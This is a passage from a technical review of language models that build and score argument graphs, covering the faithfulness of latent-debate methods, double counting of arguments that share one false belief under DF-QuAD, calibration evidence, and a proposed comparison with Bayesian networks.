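Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, treat a model's internal states at different layers as arguments for or against the answer "true", and combine them with a gradual semantics. The combined result matched the model's own answer in 84% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 92% for Mistral 7B and 97% for Llama 2 13B. Averaging the internal states gave 80%, 91% and 90%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage in faithfulness over simpler ways of analysing a model.

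These internal "arguments" are numbers without premises, so the match doesn't show that a model reaches its answers through the arguments it writes. A written graph is better understood as a new procedure for making a decision. A user can check the decision against the reasons in the graph, but the graph isn't a reliable account of what the model would have done without it.

### Several arguments from one model

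In the basic method, one model writes the arguments on both sides and scores them. If the model has learned the false claim that a drug passed a large trial, that claim can appear in several arguments and also raise their scores. This is double counting, and nobody can see the shared source because the model doesn't cite its memory.

DF-QuAD makes the problem worse as the number of arguments grows. Suppose a model writes four arguments for a claim, scores each at 0.6, and writes none against it. DF-QuAD raises the claim's score from 0.5 to 0.99. If all four arguments restate one belief, only one should count, and the score should rise only to 0.80. Dejl and colleagues' application allows up to four arguments on each side, and the 2026 training method sets no fixed number.

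None of these studies measured how often arguments from one model share a mistake. Using several models, as in the forecasting system, should help somewhat, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake. Retrieved documents help more, because their origins can at least be traced. One could test the problem directly by planting a false statement in a model's instructions and counting how many of its arguments depend on it.

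### Calibration and the missing comparison

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 75% of the claims it scores at 0.75 are true. Most of the experiments with argument graphs measured only accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, and asking directly again did best most often, in 18 of 36 tests. But they compared ways of scoring arguments only with each other, not with the confidence a model states when it isn't asked for arguments, so their results don't show whether the graph improves calibration.

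There is also reason to doubt that, without further adjustment, a claim's final score would match the share of such claims that are true. Suppose every supporting argument has a score of 0.6, every opposing one has 0.4, and the claim starts at 0.5. The claim ends at 0.60 with one argument on each side and at 0.55 with four on each side. The results differ only because of the number of arguments, which the designer chose, so at most one of them can match the share of such claims that are true.

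The evidence for better probabilities comes from work that trains models on probabilities. Sun and colleagues compared stated probabilities with exact ones, which is a stricter test than calibration, and training clearly brought them closer. So far, the benefit shown for argument graphs is that they make the basis of a verdict easier to see and correct.

None of these studies compares a language model using an argument graph with one using a Bayesian network on the same tasks. The hail problems could be used for this, with one version of the model writing and scoring arguments about the weather, another building a small network, and a third answering unaided. However, the correct probabilities for these problems come from a Bayesian network, which might favour the second version, much as the Bayesian answers were marked as correct in BARD. Forecasting questions would be fairer because the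 answers can be checked against what happened, but measuring calibration well would take hundreds of them.
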